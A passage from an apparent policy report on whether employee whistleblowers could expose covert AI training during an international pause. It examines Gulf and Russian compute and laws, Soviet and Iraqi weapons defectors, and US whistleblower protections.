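The approval for 35,000 chips each comes from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The campus estimate assumes each chip needs as much power as in Humain's first phase, which The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) puts at 14 megawatts for about 6,000 chips. In May 2026, the Emirati ambassador in Washington said that the first American chips had arrived, without saying how many, and that the 200 megawatts would be running "very soon" (Ata, *UAE receives first batch of advanced American AI chips*).

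G42 and Humain could not easily use all of this for a secret run, because much of it is for American customers, who would notice if their chips were being used for someone else's model. G42 is building the campus's first large cluster, Stargate UAE, for OpenAI. Humain plans to install another 21,000 or so chips from mid-2027, but has set aside most of them for an unnamed American client.

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), an Abu Dhabi government research centre, has trained its own large models, including Falcon 180B, which it built in 2023 on up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon. That run used roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, about 4% of the benchmark.

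Russia's main developers are Yandex and the bank Sber. In February 2026 CNews, a Russian technology site, described Sber's two supercomputers as hopelessly outdated. Neither was among the world's 100 fastest, and both companies' machines relied on American chips. According to Computerra, Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, said in September that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones because of a lack of computing power.

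Public rankings probably understate what Russia has, since a company that obtained chips despite sanctions would have little reason to advertise them. In November 2026 Sber released GigaChat 4, which anyone can download. iXBT.com reports that it rivals leading open models from China, though the scores are Sber's own. Experts consulted by the business newspaper Vedomosti estimate that it cost 4 to 6 billion roubles to develop, roughly $50 million to $75 million.

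Sber may also be planning a much larger third supercomputer, on which it could spend at least 500 billion roubles (over $6 billion), according to unnamed sources in Vedomosti's *Сбербанк планирует создать третий суперкомпьютер за 500 млрд рублей* (2026). Sber did not comment. For now, Russian developers would matter most to a pause with a low limit. If the limit were 10^24 operations, a training run on Chervonenkis could exceed it in about two months.

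### Treason and "confidential cooperation" in Russia

The Russian state owns just over half of Sber, so a report to Sber's management or to a ministry would stay with the employer or its owner. Yandex is privately owned. Its Dutch parent sold the Russian business in 2024 to a group of Russian investors that included Yandex managers. Yandex could more plausibly than Sber hide a covert training run from the Kremlin, and a report to the Russian authorities might then work. But Russia has no general whistleblower law. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, gave first approval in 2017 to a bill protecting people who report corruption, but never passed it.

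In Russia, a citizen who reports covert training to a foreign state, a foreign organisation or an international one could be committing treason under Article 275 of the Criminal Code, which carries 12 years to life. The article covers giving these recipients state secrets or any other help in activities against Russia's security, so prosecutors do not always need to prove that a secret was disclosed. In China, supplying one piece of unclassified intelligence normally carries at most five years.

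Article 275.1, which Russia added in July 2022, is even closer to what a whistleblower programme would involve. It punishes a citizen who enters into "confidential cooperation" with a foreign state or organisation to help it act against Russia's security. The maximum sentence is eight years, even if the citizen handed nothing over. An engineer's regular private meetings with a verifier would fit the description of confidential cooperation. The engineer could argue that checking an agreement Russia had signed does not threaten its security, but would have to persuade a court in a closed hearing.

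Russia's prosecutions of hypersonics scientists suggest how hard that would be. Between June 2022 and April 2023 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, arrested three scientists from a Novosibirsk institute that studies flight at more than five times the speed of sound. Courts sentenced Anatoly Maslov to 14 years, the institute's director Alexander Shiplyuk to 15, and Valery Zvegintsev to 12 and a half. Reuters reported that investigators suspected Shiplyuk of revealing secrets at a conference in China in 2017, and that he said the information was freely available online. Colleagues wrote in an open letter that the institute had checked the men's papers and talks for restricted material and found none. The trials were secret, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

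Official approval did not protect the Russian scientist Viktor Kudryavtsev, whom the FSB arrested in 2018, at 74, for allegedly sending secrets to a research institute in Belgium. His own institute had been working with the Belgian one on an EU-funded project. He denied the charge and died in 2021 before any trial. An engineer who spoke to a verifier with Moscow's permission might worry that a later government or a different agency would see those conversations as treason.

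Hypersonic flight is a weapons field, unlike commercial AI work such as building a bank's chatbot. There seems to be no public case of a Russian AI engineer being charged with treason for describing a model. But people at private technology companies are not exempt from treason charges. In 2023 a Moscow court sentenced Ilya Sachkov, founder of the cybersecurity firm Group-IB, to 14 years for treason, again in secret. He also denied the charge.

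Engineers who would risk prosecution by reporting covert training from inside Russia can often leave the country first. Officials can bar people who have had access to highly classified information from going abroad, normally for up to five years after they last saw it. Most other engineers can still fly to Turkey or Armenia without a visa. Russia's digital minister said in late 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists were abroad. Some former Yandex engineers now work for Nebius, the cloud company that was once Yandex's parent. Like Chinese researchers abroad, Russian engineers who have left could help a verifier judge a claim about a new training run, but they would not have seen the run themselves.

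### Rulers as owners, foreigners as staff

Gulf developers are closer to their rulers than most Chinese developers. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. The company is sovereign-backed, though its investors also include Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company, so an engineer who took a complaint about it to the top of the Saudi government would be complaining to its chairman.

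The UAE and Saudi Arabia both recruit AI specialists abroad, and foreigners make up almost nine in ten residents of the UAE and more than four in ten in Saudi Arabia. A foreign engineer often has parents, savings and a passport outside the host state's reach. Going home is an ordinary trip, and the local treason laws that cover citizens may not apply to foreigners.

The nearest precedent is Project Raven, a secret Emirati surveillance operation that employed more than a dozen former American intelligence staff. Reuters exposed it in 2019 with the help of Lori Stroud, who had worked at the US National Security Agency. She told Reuters she had accepted the spying on foreigners but objected when she found Americans among the targets. After she asked about it, her managers put her on leave and took her phones and passport. Two months later they let her go home, where she contacted the FBI.

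Her account supports the idea that foreign staff can bring a Gulf state's secrets out. It also shows the risk of raising concerns before leaving the country, since she did so inside the project and then could not leave for two months. She had also worked there for years before she objected. In 2021 three other Americans from the operation agreed to pay about $1.7 million to settle US charges of hacking and breaking export rules. An engineer who had helped with covert training might therefore fear prosecution at home as well as in Abu Dhabi.

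Most foreign workers in the Gulf need an employer to sponsor their residence. If G42 dismissed an engineer, the family would have a limited time to find another sponsor or leave, and the children would lose their school places. The UAE's ten-year "golden visa", which many specialists hold, does not depend on one employer, but the state can still cancel it and deport the holder without a trial. In Saudi Arabia, a 2021 reform let many foreign workers leave without their employer's consent, though the employer is notified.

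The threat of deportation deters people from speaking, but it does little to silence those who already want to. An American deported to California can talk to anyone. A Chinese or Russian engineer deported from Abu Dhabi could be sent to a country that treats the disclosure as a crime, and an engineer from a poorer country might lose an income that supports a family. A government planning a secret training run could also send most foreign staff home first and give the work to citizens and a few trusted foreigners. A verifier should therefore not count every foreign employee as a likely source.

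Detention is rarer but silences people more effectively. The UAE arrested Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student, in May 2018 and sentenced him to life in prison that November for spying, which he denied. It pardoned him within a week, after protests from Britain. Saudi Arabia detained Ahmed al-Doush, a British bank analyst, in 2024 and sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2025, reportedly over social media activity. Saudi citizens have more reason to fear for their relatives. After Saad Aljabri, a former intelligence official, fled to Canada, Saudi authorities imprisoned two of his adult children.

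### What Gulf law protects and punishes

The whistleblower laws in both countries are recent and mostly concern financial wrongdoing or serious crime. Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial zone with its own courts, adopted rules in 2024 that protect staff who report financial crime or breaches of the zone's regulations. The rules could help an engineer only if the employer was registered in the zone and the training run involved such a crime or breach. Federal criminal law still applies inside the zone. Dubai has a separate law for people who report economic crimes to one of its agencies, but G42 and TII are in Abu Dhabi.

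Elsewhere in the UAE, an employer may not dismiss someone for making a serious complaint to the labour ministry if the complaint proves valid. Compensation for such a dismissal is at most three months' pay, and the ministry deals with wages and working conditions, not AI training.

Saudi Arabia passed a law in 2024 to protect whistleblowers, witnesses and victims. The public prosecutor can hide a person's identity or arrange protection, but the law is for people who help the Saudi authorities in cases of serious crime. It would not cover reports of covert training unless such training became a serious crime, and even then it would not cover a message to a foreign verifier.

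The penalties for disclosure are much clearer. The UAE's 2021 cybercrime law punishes people who leak confidential government data or use the internet to reveal secrets they learned at work. A 2011 Saudi law allows up to 20 years in prison for disclosing classified information, and its broad definition of a public employee may include staff of a state-owned company such as Humain. A foreigner who reported only after leaving could avoid arrest, but might never be able to return or pass through a Gulf airport safely.

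| | Russia | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the developer? | The state controls Sber; Russian investors own Yandex | State-backed and American investors own G42; the government runs TII | The state's wealth fund owns Humain |
| Who employs the staff? | Russian companies, mainly hiring Russians | State-linked employers and foreign suppliers, with many foreigners | A state company and foreign suppliers, with Saudis and foreigners |
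| Can staff leave? | Usually, unless they have handled secrets | Foreigners usually can, but may lose their residence | Foreigners usually can, but the employer may learn of it |
| Where could a report go? | Russian authorities, or a verifier once abroad | Emirati authorities, the engineer's home government or American export officials | Saudi authorities, the engineer's home government or American export officials |

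### Could a chip supplier or Washington receive the report?

Gulf developers depend on American chips, which gives the engineer another place to report covert training. According to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*, Humain runs equipment from Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Cisco. A supplier's technician who visits to repair a cluster may see that it is far busier than its owner claims. The technician works for an American company, so no Gulf ruler can dismiss them. Russian developers also use American chips, but the manufacturers don't send them technicians.

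The US Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the text of a rule that took effect in July. The rule lets G42 and its cloud division buy advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. After that, they must have become American companies or obtained a new approval. G42 would risk losing its supply of these chips if it cheated on a pause, and American officials have a reason to listen to its staff.

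But these officials look for chips that go to the wrong place, and a covert run could use chips that never left an approved building. G42 also operates under a US-approved compliance framework, according to Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025). If the framework's conditions don't cover the size of a training run, the engineer has no export violation to report. Staff may find it hard to check what the conditions cover. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommends publishing the security and reporting requirements for chip sales to G42 and Humain. Washington could solve the problem by adding the training limit to those requirements.

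The July rule also lets Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry, buy the chips without a licence, and their permission has no expiry date. A training run by the military would involve fewer foreign staff and none of G42's American shareholders.

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that the government collects as a result of their reports about chips. They would not have to be American and could report anonymously, though they might have to identify themselves to be paid. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). It is not yet law, and it was not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the annual defence package in December, according to Eastland's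 *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

The bill is modelled on an American whistleblower programme for securities fraud, which has helped bring in over $6 billion in penalties in a decade, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS. A G42 engineer could claim a reward for exposing smuggled chips, but not for exposing a training run on legal ones. The bill also offers no visa, which a foreign engineer about to lose their residence might need more than money.

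American officials may not always want to hear such a report. According to EnterpriseAM, the chip rule is tied to military bases, the war against Iran and an Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. An official might prefer to raise the matter privately with the Emirati government and not tell other members of the pause. If the covert run belonged to an American developer renting chips in the Gulf, the American government might be protecting the violator. The engineer would then need a verifier independent of both governments.

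## How did insiders expose secret weapons programmes in closed states?

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme. More than 17 years passed before a senior scientist described the programme to a foreign government. Other insiders revealed secret Soviet nerve agents and helped to expose Iraq's germ weapons. These are the nearest precedents for an AI engineer who wants to report covert training ordered by the state. They suggest that insiders do report such programmes, but often only after years, and usually after leaving the country.

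### What did Soviet staff know?

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both, according to University of Maryland slides on the programme (2013). When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

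By then the Soviet Union had created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that developed germ weapons under military control. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, writes that the Soviet leadership set it up in 1973 and 1974, and that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of its 52 sites. Davis, a former British intelligence official, estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height and that separate military institutes employed another 15,000. Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, gives a lower figure of 25,000 for Biopreparat.

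Most of these people officially knew only a cover story. The authorities told local residents that an institute did civilian research, and told anyone who learned that the work was secret that it was meant to defend the country against germ attack. Only people with a special clearance were officially told that the programme was making weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance, according to the University of Maryland slides.

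Zilinskas (2006) also concludes in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not know the ultimate purpose of their work. But Igor Domaradsky, a senior scientist in the programme, thought that only a child could have failed to guess. Former staff had an obvious reason to claim ignorance afterwards, so it is hard to know how many knew enough to report a violation.

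If Vector's proportion had held across all 65,000 employees, about 460 people would have had full clearance, fewer than the 529 contributors Meta named for Llama 3. Nobody knows whether other institutes had a similar proportion, but even a large workforce may contain few people who can say with confidence what a project is for.

Many staff also knew little about the treaty. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* reported that it had come into force but did not print the articles that explained what it prohibited. Scientists at military institutes heard about the treaty, but their superiors told them the Americans were breaking it too. Staff at Biopreparat later said nobody had told them about it. An AI engineer who had never seen the text of a pause agreement could also be unaware of what it prohibited.

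### Vladimir Pasechnik, 1989

Foreign governments had suspected a violation for years. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who had defected in 1978, wrote in a 1985 memoir that the Soviet military had never intended to give up germ weapons. But he was not a scientist and could not describe the laboratories.

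By the mid-to-late 1980s, British intelligence believed that the programme existed. The former official Dr. Christopher Davis told PBS Frontline that his colleagues knew "quite a lot of the bones" but lacked details, particularly about the weapons. They also faced scepticism from academics and politicians.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad since the 1970s, supplied those details after defecting on a business trip in October 1989. Urban, who interviewed him, writes that he was visiting Britain, while Zilinskas writes that he walked into the British embassy in Paris. Pasechnik told British intelligence that the programme extended across the Soviet Union and that scientists were trying to make plague resistant to antibiotics. His account convinced officials that some of the weapons were meant for use against whole populations as well as on the battlefield.

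Pasechnik told Urban that he defected out of disgust and a wish to help stop the programme. He had learned its aims from top-secret documents, but said he discovered only after leaving that it broke an international treaty. He therefore had a strong moral motive to report before he knew of any violation.

He defected 17 and a half years after the Soviet Union signed the convention and 14 and a half years after it took effect. The response was also slow. British officials questioned him for months and shared what he said with the United States. On 14 May 1990, the two countries' ambassadors in Moscow protested privately.

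Soviet officials had expected it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes internal documents showing that they realised how much Pasechnik could reveal and decided to continue the deception. The day after the protest, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was still using talking points that denied the country had any biological weapons.

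A British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, about 15 months after Pasechnik defected. Davis, who was on the team, described the hosts' behaviour at one site in an interview with PBS Frontline. When the inspectors entered a dark steel chamber, their hosts said the bulb was missing or the switch was broken. A colleague handed Davis a small torch, but one of the hosts grabbed it and would not let go. The inspectors found dents in the chamber's door, which they believed came from explosive tests, but the hosts said workmen had made them with a hammer.

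According to Hoffman, the team left more suspicious than before but without an admission. The inspectors knew from Pasechnik what to look for, but the long delay had given the Soviet authorities time to clean up. A verifier that spent 15 months negotiating access to a data centre might likewise find that the operators had deleted the model and its logs.

The public learned of the programme even later. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged it in 1992, and the British press first named Pasechnik in January 1993. According to the University of Maryland slides, Britain and the United States wanted to settle the matter quietly and avoid weakening Gorbachev. Because the two governments kept the information private, other members of the treaty could not act on it.

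### Ken Alibek, 1992

Kanatjan Alibekov, who later called himself Ken Alibek, was Biopreparat's deputy director. In 1990 he took the programme's written answer to the British and American protest to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov replied that he knew none of it was true. By then both men knew about the deception, and neither exposed it.

Alibek defected only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he says that he resigned from Biopreparat in 1992 after 17 years and fled to the United States with his family. He says his interviews gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of Biopreparat's work. By then Pasechnik had revealed the programme and Yeltsin had admitted it, so Alibek's main contribution was detail. Davis says that his defection also helped to convince Britain and the United States that offensive work was continuing under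 Yeltsin.

Another defector, from Pasechnik's old institute, had already helped the two governments press for an agreement on further inspections in September 1992. After one insider had talked, foreign officials knew what to ask the next one.

Even so, some claims about the programme are still disputed. Davis writes that intercontinental missiles with plague warheads were available before 1985. The University of Maryland slides reject this, saying that the missile work stalled and that Alibek did not mention such a weapon when American officials questioned him. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a paper on AI agreements, repeats the claim. A verifier would need to check each part of an insider's account separately, because a source can be right that a programme exists while details that circulate with the account are wrong.

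The defectors also came from only one side of the programme, Biopreparat. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that nobody from the Soviet defence ministry had yet spoken truthfully about its biological weapons work, which he considered larger and more important than Biopreparat's. Western inspectors never got into the ministry's main sites. If a state moved covert training from a commercial developer to a military site, the developer's staff might likewise be able to report only the part they had seen.

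### Vil Mirzayanov, 1991 to 1994

Vil Mirzayanov revealed a secret weapons programme without leaving Russia. He was a chemist and head of counterintelligence at a Moscow institute that developed chemical weapons. The institute employed about 3,500 people in Moscow and more than 2,000 at its branches, according to *A History of the Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons Program* (Leitenberg, 2019). It is unclear how many of them knew about Novichok, the family of nerve agents the institute had been developing since the early 1970s.

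No treaty banned this research when it began. But in April 1987 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union was ending all chemical weapons production. Four years later, he secretly awarded the Lenin Prize to the institute's director and two generals for developing Novichok agents and producing them at a pilot plant.

Mirzayanov first wrote about the work in a Moscow newspaper in the autumn of 1991. He gave more details in an article with the environmental chemist Lev Fyodorov, published in *Moscow News* on 20 September 1992. This was some 20 years after the programme began and more than five years after Gorbachev's promise. Mirzayanov explained his decision for an article reproduced in *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas* (Moynihan, 1994), saying it had occurred to him that he was "engaged in a criminal enterprise".

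The Security Ministry, the KGB's successor, detained both men on 22 October. It released Fyodorov after a day, according to The Moscow Times' *Scientists Arrested For Article*, but held Mirzayanov for 11 days and charged him with disclosing state secrets. Chemical weapons were not then on the official list of secrets, but in March 1993 the prime minister added them retroactively. Chinese officials could do something similar to an AI engineer, since they can decide after a leak whether the information was secret.

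Mirzayanov's closed trial began in January 1994. He refused to take part, and the authorities jailed him again until 22 February. Foreign scientists, human rights groups and the American government had objected to the case, and on 11 March prosecutors dropped it, finding that he had committed no crime. He had lost his job, and for a time his family lived on small grants from human rights organisations. He later sued for compensation and won, as The Moscow Times' *Landmark Court Case Won by Mirzayanov* reported.

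Mirzayanov's disclosure encouraged colleagues to speak. *Post-Soviet Sakharovs*, an article Waller wrote before the trial, describes Vladimir Uglev, who had helped to design the agents. Uglev published his own account in 1993 and relied on his immunity as a local councillor to protect him. Another chemist, Andrei Zheleznyakov, had been severely poisoned in a laboratory accident. He kept quiet for five years because his pension depended on it, but spoke in support of Mirzayanov in late 1992. He died the following July.

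Waller writes that the chemists first tried to raise their concerns internally, without success, and could not bypass their superiors to reach the elected leadership. This resembles the anonymous Huawei author's account of colleagues whose managers stopped them from reporting, although the chemists faced prison and the Huawei staff mainly feared for their jobs.

Mirzayanov's success is weak evidence of what would happen in China today. Russia in 1992 had newspapers willing to print his claims and politicians who pressed for his release. Its government also wanted Western money to help destroy chemical weapons. A Chinese engineer could not count on any of these.

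Publication did not lead to quick action against the weapons either. Negotiators had finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention less than two weeks before the *Moscow News* article appeared. Leitenberg writes that nobody wanted to reopen the talks to add Novichok agents to the convention's lists of chemicals. Russia never declared the agents. Member states added them to the lists only in 2019, the year after someone used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England.

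### Hussein Kamel, 1995

In Iraq, an insider's departure had an effect before he had told inspectors anything. Hussein Kamel, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the country's secret weapons programmes, fled to Jordan on 8 August 1995. The United Nations disarmament commission, UNSCOM, had been inspecting Iraq since 1991, when the Security Council ordered the country to declare and give up its banned weapons.

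The inspectors had already found that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted producing germ agents but still denied putting them into weapons. Many inspectors were more satisfied about the other programmes. The journalist Robin Wright told PBS that many believed Iraq had handed over most of its weapons and were prepared to say so.

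Within two weeks of Kamel's defection, Iraq dropped an ultimatum to UNSCOM and invited its chairman, Rolf Ekéus, to Baghdad, according to MEES's *Husain Kamil's Defection Dampens Hopes Of Lifting Of Sanctions* (1995). Iraqi officials then admitted that Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with germ agents. On 20 August they led Ekéus to a chicken farm that held boxes of weapons documents, and claimed that Kamel had hidden them there. Ekéus did not interview Kamel in Amman until 22 August, as UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records.

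Iraq apparently expected Kamel to reveal the programme and wanted to confess first. Taylor, in *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, writes that the programme's extent surprised many people, even after more than four years of inspections. Iraq had made about 84,000 litres of anthrax and 380,000 litres of botulinum toxin, according to figures in Davis. A government breaking a pause might also confess if it learned that a senior engineer had fled, but the Soviet response to Pasechnik shows that this is far from certain. Iraq was under heavy sanctions and already had inspectors in the country, which made continued denial riskier.

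Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, but this part of his account received much less attention. President George W. Bush referred to Kamel's defection in October 2002 when making the case for war. Democracy Now! later contrasted such references with the interview transcript, which *Newsweek* had obtained. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles. Kamel had been broadly right, but officials who wanted to show that Iraq was dangerous had emphasised only the parts of his account that supported their case.

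He died before this happened. In February 1996 he returned to Iraq after Saddam promised to pardon him, and gunmen killed him within days.

### Curveball's false report

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, the Iraqi source Western intelligence called "Curveball", was wrong about the programme itself. He was a chemical engineer who arrived in Germany in 1999 and applied for asylum. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making germ weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks, and that he had worked on them. The Germans passed his account to the American Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

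His story sounded plausible. He had worked as an engineer in Baghdad, he gave technical details, and mobile laboratories would have explained why inspectors had found nothing. Iraq's history of deception also made the story easier to believe. But German intelligence did not let American officials question him directly, so the Americans relied on summaries of what he had said.

Other sources appeared to support him. One was an Iraqi defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled a fabricator in May 2002, but his claims remained in American assessments because the warning did not reach the analysts who needed it. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council. A few days later, UN inspectors visited a site that Curveball had named and found no sign of the laboratories, but the invasion went ahead in March.

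An American presidential commission concluded in 2005 that Curveball had invented his account. He admitted this to *The Guardian* in 2011, saying he had wanted to bring down Saddam's government. An engineer from a closed AI developer might have a similar motive or exaggerate to obtain asylum.

False reports are especially dangerous when real ones are rare. A verifier that has waited years for an insider may be reluctant to doubt the first one who appears, and may have no way to check the account with the insider's colleagues. Electricity records or an inspection could help test a claim that thousands of chips are running a covert job at a particular site. The verifier should be much more cautious about a claim it has no way to confirm independently.

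### How long would a verifier have to wait?

| Insider | Number who might have known | Route | Delay | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasechnik, 1989 | Up to about 65,000 staff, probably few with full clearance | Defected on a business trip; spoke to British intelligence | 17½ years after the treaty was signed | Sverdlovsk outbreak and earlier intelligence |
| Alibek, 1992 | The same programme | Left after the Soviet collapse; spoke to American officials | 20 years after signature | Pasechnik, the 1991 visits and Yeltsin's admission |
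| Mirzayanov, 1991–92 | Unknown; about 6,000 worked at his institute | Published in Moscow newspapers | About 20 years after work began; 4½ after Gorbachev's promise | Later accounts from colleagues |
| Kamel, 1995 | Unknown | Fled to Jordan; spoke to UN inspectors | 4 years and 4 months after the UN ordered disarmament | Import records and Iraq's partial admission |
| Curveball, 1999–2001 | Nobody, since the laboratories did not exist | Sought asylum; spoke to German intelligence | Not applicable | Nothing that withstood checking |

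To estimate roughly what these delays would mean for a pause, suppose that insiders come forward at a steady average rate. The chance of a disclosure within time *t* is then 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the average wait. If *T* is 17½ years, as in Pasechnik's case, the chance of a disclosure in any six months is about 3%. With Kamel's shorter delay, it is about 11%.

Suppose a verifier starts out thinking that covert training is as likely as not, and hears nothing for six months. Its estimate should fall from 50% to about 49% using the Soviet figure, or about 47% using the Iraqi one. Over the five-year pause in Plan A, the chance of a disclosure would rise to 25% using the Soviet figure or 68% using the Iraqi one, but by then the violator might have finished several training runs.

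These numbers are only illustrative, because one case is a poor basis for an average and disclosures do not come at a steady rate. Most of the Soviet disclosures came as the state weakened and then collapsed. An AI engineer might also act sooner than the weapons scientists did, since a short message is easier to send than it was in 1980 and the danger may seem more immediate. But a training run could end within months, before anyone who disliked it had a chance to travel.

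The table also omits any secret programme that nobody ever exposed, so the true average wait could be much longer. It could also be shorter, because intelligence services may have received early reports from insiders they have never named. Some exposures have uncertain origins. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work, as Wasil and colleagues recount, but outsiders still do not know whether its information came from Iranian insiders or a foreign intelligence service.

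Pasechnik, Alibek and Kamel all held senior posts, which gave them a broad view of their programmes and made foreign governments take them seriously. China's travel controls apply mainly to people in comparable positions in AI. Junior staff can leave more easily, but a technician who had seen one unexplained job on a cluster could not describe a whole national programme as Pasechnik did. The verifier would need other evidence to work out what the job was, and would have to collect it before the run ended.

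## Does employee evidence work only in open societies?

No. Insiders in closed states sometimes expose secret programmes, as the Soviet and Iraqi defectors did, and insiders in open societies often keep quiet or suffer for speaking. Reports are still more likely in open societies, mainly because the person who makes one will probably not go to prison. But this advantage shrinks when a democratic government classifies the project, or when only a few people know about it.

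### What happens to whistleblowers in open societies?

Beri and Baker chose their 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, and 73% of them were in the United States.

Between 57% and 67% of these whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Beri and Baker give ranges because they could not establish every fact in every case. Employers or colleagues harassed 27% to 37% of them, and 20% to 30% unfairly lost their jobs. At least four received death threats, including three who worked for private companies. Reporting damaged the careers of about half the sample, though it helped a few.

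At least 67% of the people who reported told somebody, inside or outside the organisation, within a year of discovering the problem. But in the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end, it lasted a median of about three years and an average of about seven. These periods include the time before the whistleblower found out and the time before anyone acted on the report. Even so, a verifier of a pause would need to detect covert training sooner.

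The study can't show how often employees in open societies report wrongdoing, because it includes only people who succeeded in passing on what they knew. Lists of notable whistleblowers leave out an accountant who noticed a fraud and said nothing, or one whose complaint went no further than a manager. Beri and Baker tried to compensate by recording what they could about colleagues who had stayed silent, but this information was too patchy to publish.

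The lists also favour famous cases, which may explain why only four of the 30 whistleblowers (13%) sought anonymity. A person whose name never came out is less likely to become well known. The share who suffered retaliation could be misleading for a similar reason, since a dismissal or death threat makes a case more newsworthy. Thousands of people report wrongdoing without attracting attention. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people.

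Other evidence suggests that staff reports are valuable in open societies. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) cites a 2007 report in which the National Whistleblower Center credited whistleblowers with detecting 43% of fraud cases in private companies and professional auditors with 19%. These figures suggest that a verifier should listen to staff as well as audit data centres. However, they cover only detected fraud, so they do not suggest that a company is honest when its staff report nothing.

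Most of the organisations in Beri and Baker's sample were also much larger than an AI developer's training team. The median organisation had about 38,000 employees, and another whistleblower had already reported on at least two-thirds of the organisations.

### What protects staff at American and European AI developers?

Until recently, staff at American AI developers had little legal protection if they warned the public about a danger that broke no law. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although this put almost $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Journalists helped him more than the law did, and an engineer in a closed society could not count on similar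 coverage.

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has protected some staff at developers that train the largest models, namely employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They are protected when they report a breach of SB 53 or a specific danger arising from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports.

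A safety researcher who discovered covert training could use this law if the model seemed dangerous enough. A cluster technician probably could not, because assessing risk is not part of the job. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. It would help the technician only if covert training was illegal, which it might not be if the pause was just a promise between companies.

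SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company. It doesn't mention foreign verifiers or journalists. An engineer in San Francisco could therefore report to the American authorities with protection and hope that they passed the report on, or tell a foreign verifier or journalist directly with much less protection. Giving trade secrets to a foreign government can lead to 15 years in prison under American law. An engineer who told a Chinese inspector only that a run existed would have a good defence, but might not want to risk a trial.

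No US federal law specifically protects AI staff. The main federal whistleblower statute covers government employees, and the laws for private companies cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would fill some of the gap by protecting employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law was broken. Sayidali and colleagues consider this standard much broader than California's.

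Grassley's bill also covers former employees and independent contractors but offers no rewards, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. He tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent in late September, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Grassley's bill was still pending in November.

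The state protections may not last in their present form either. A federal package before Congress would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to a congressional office quoted by Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

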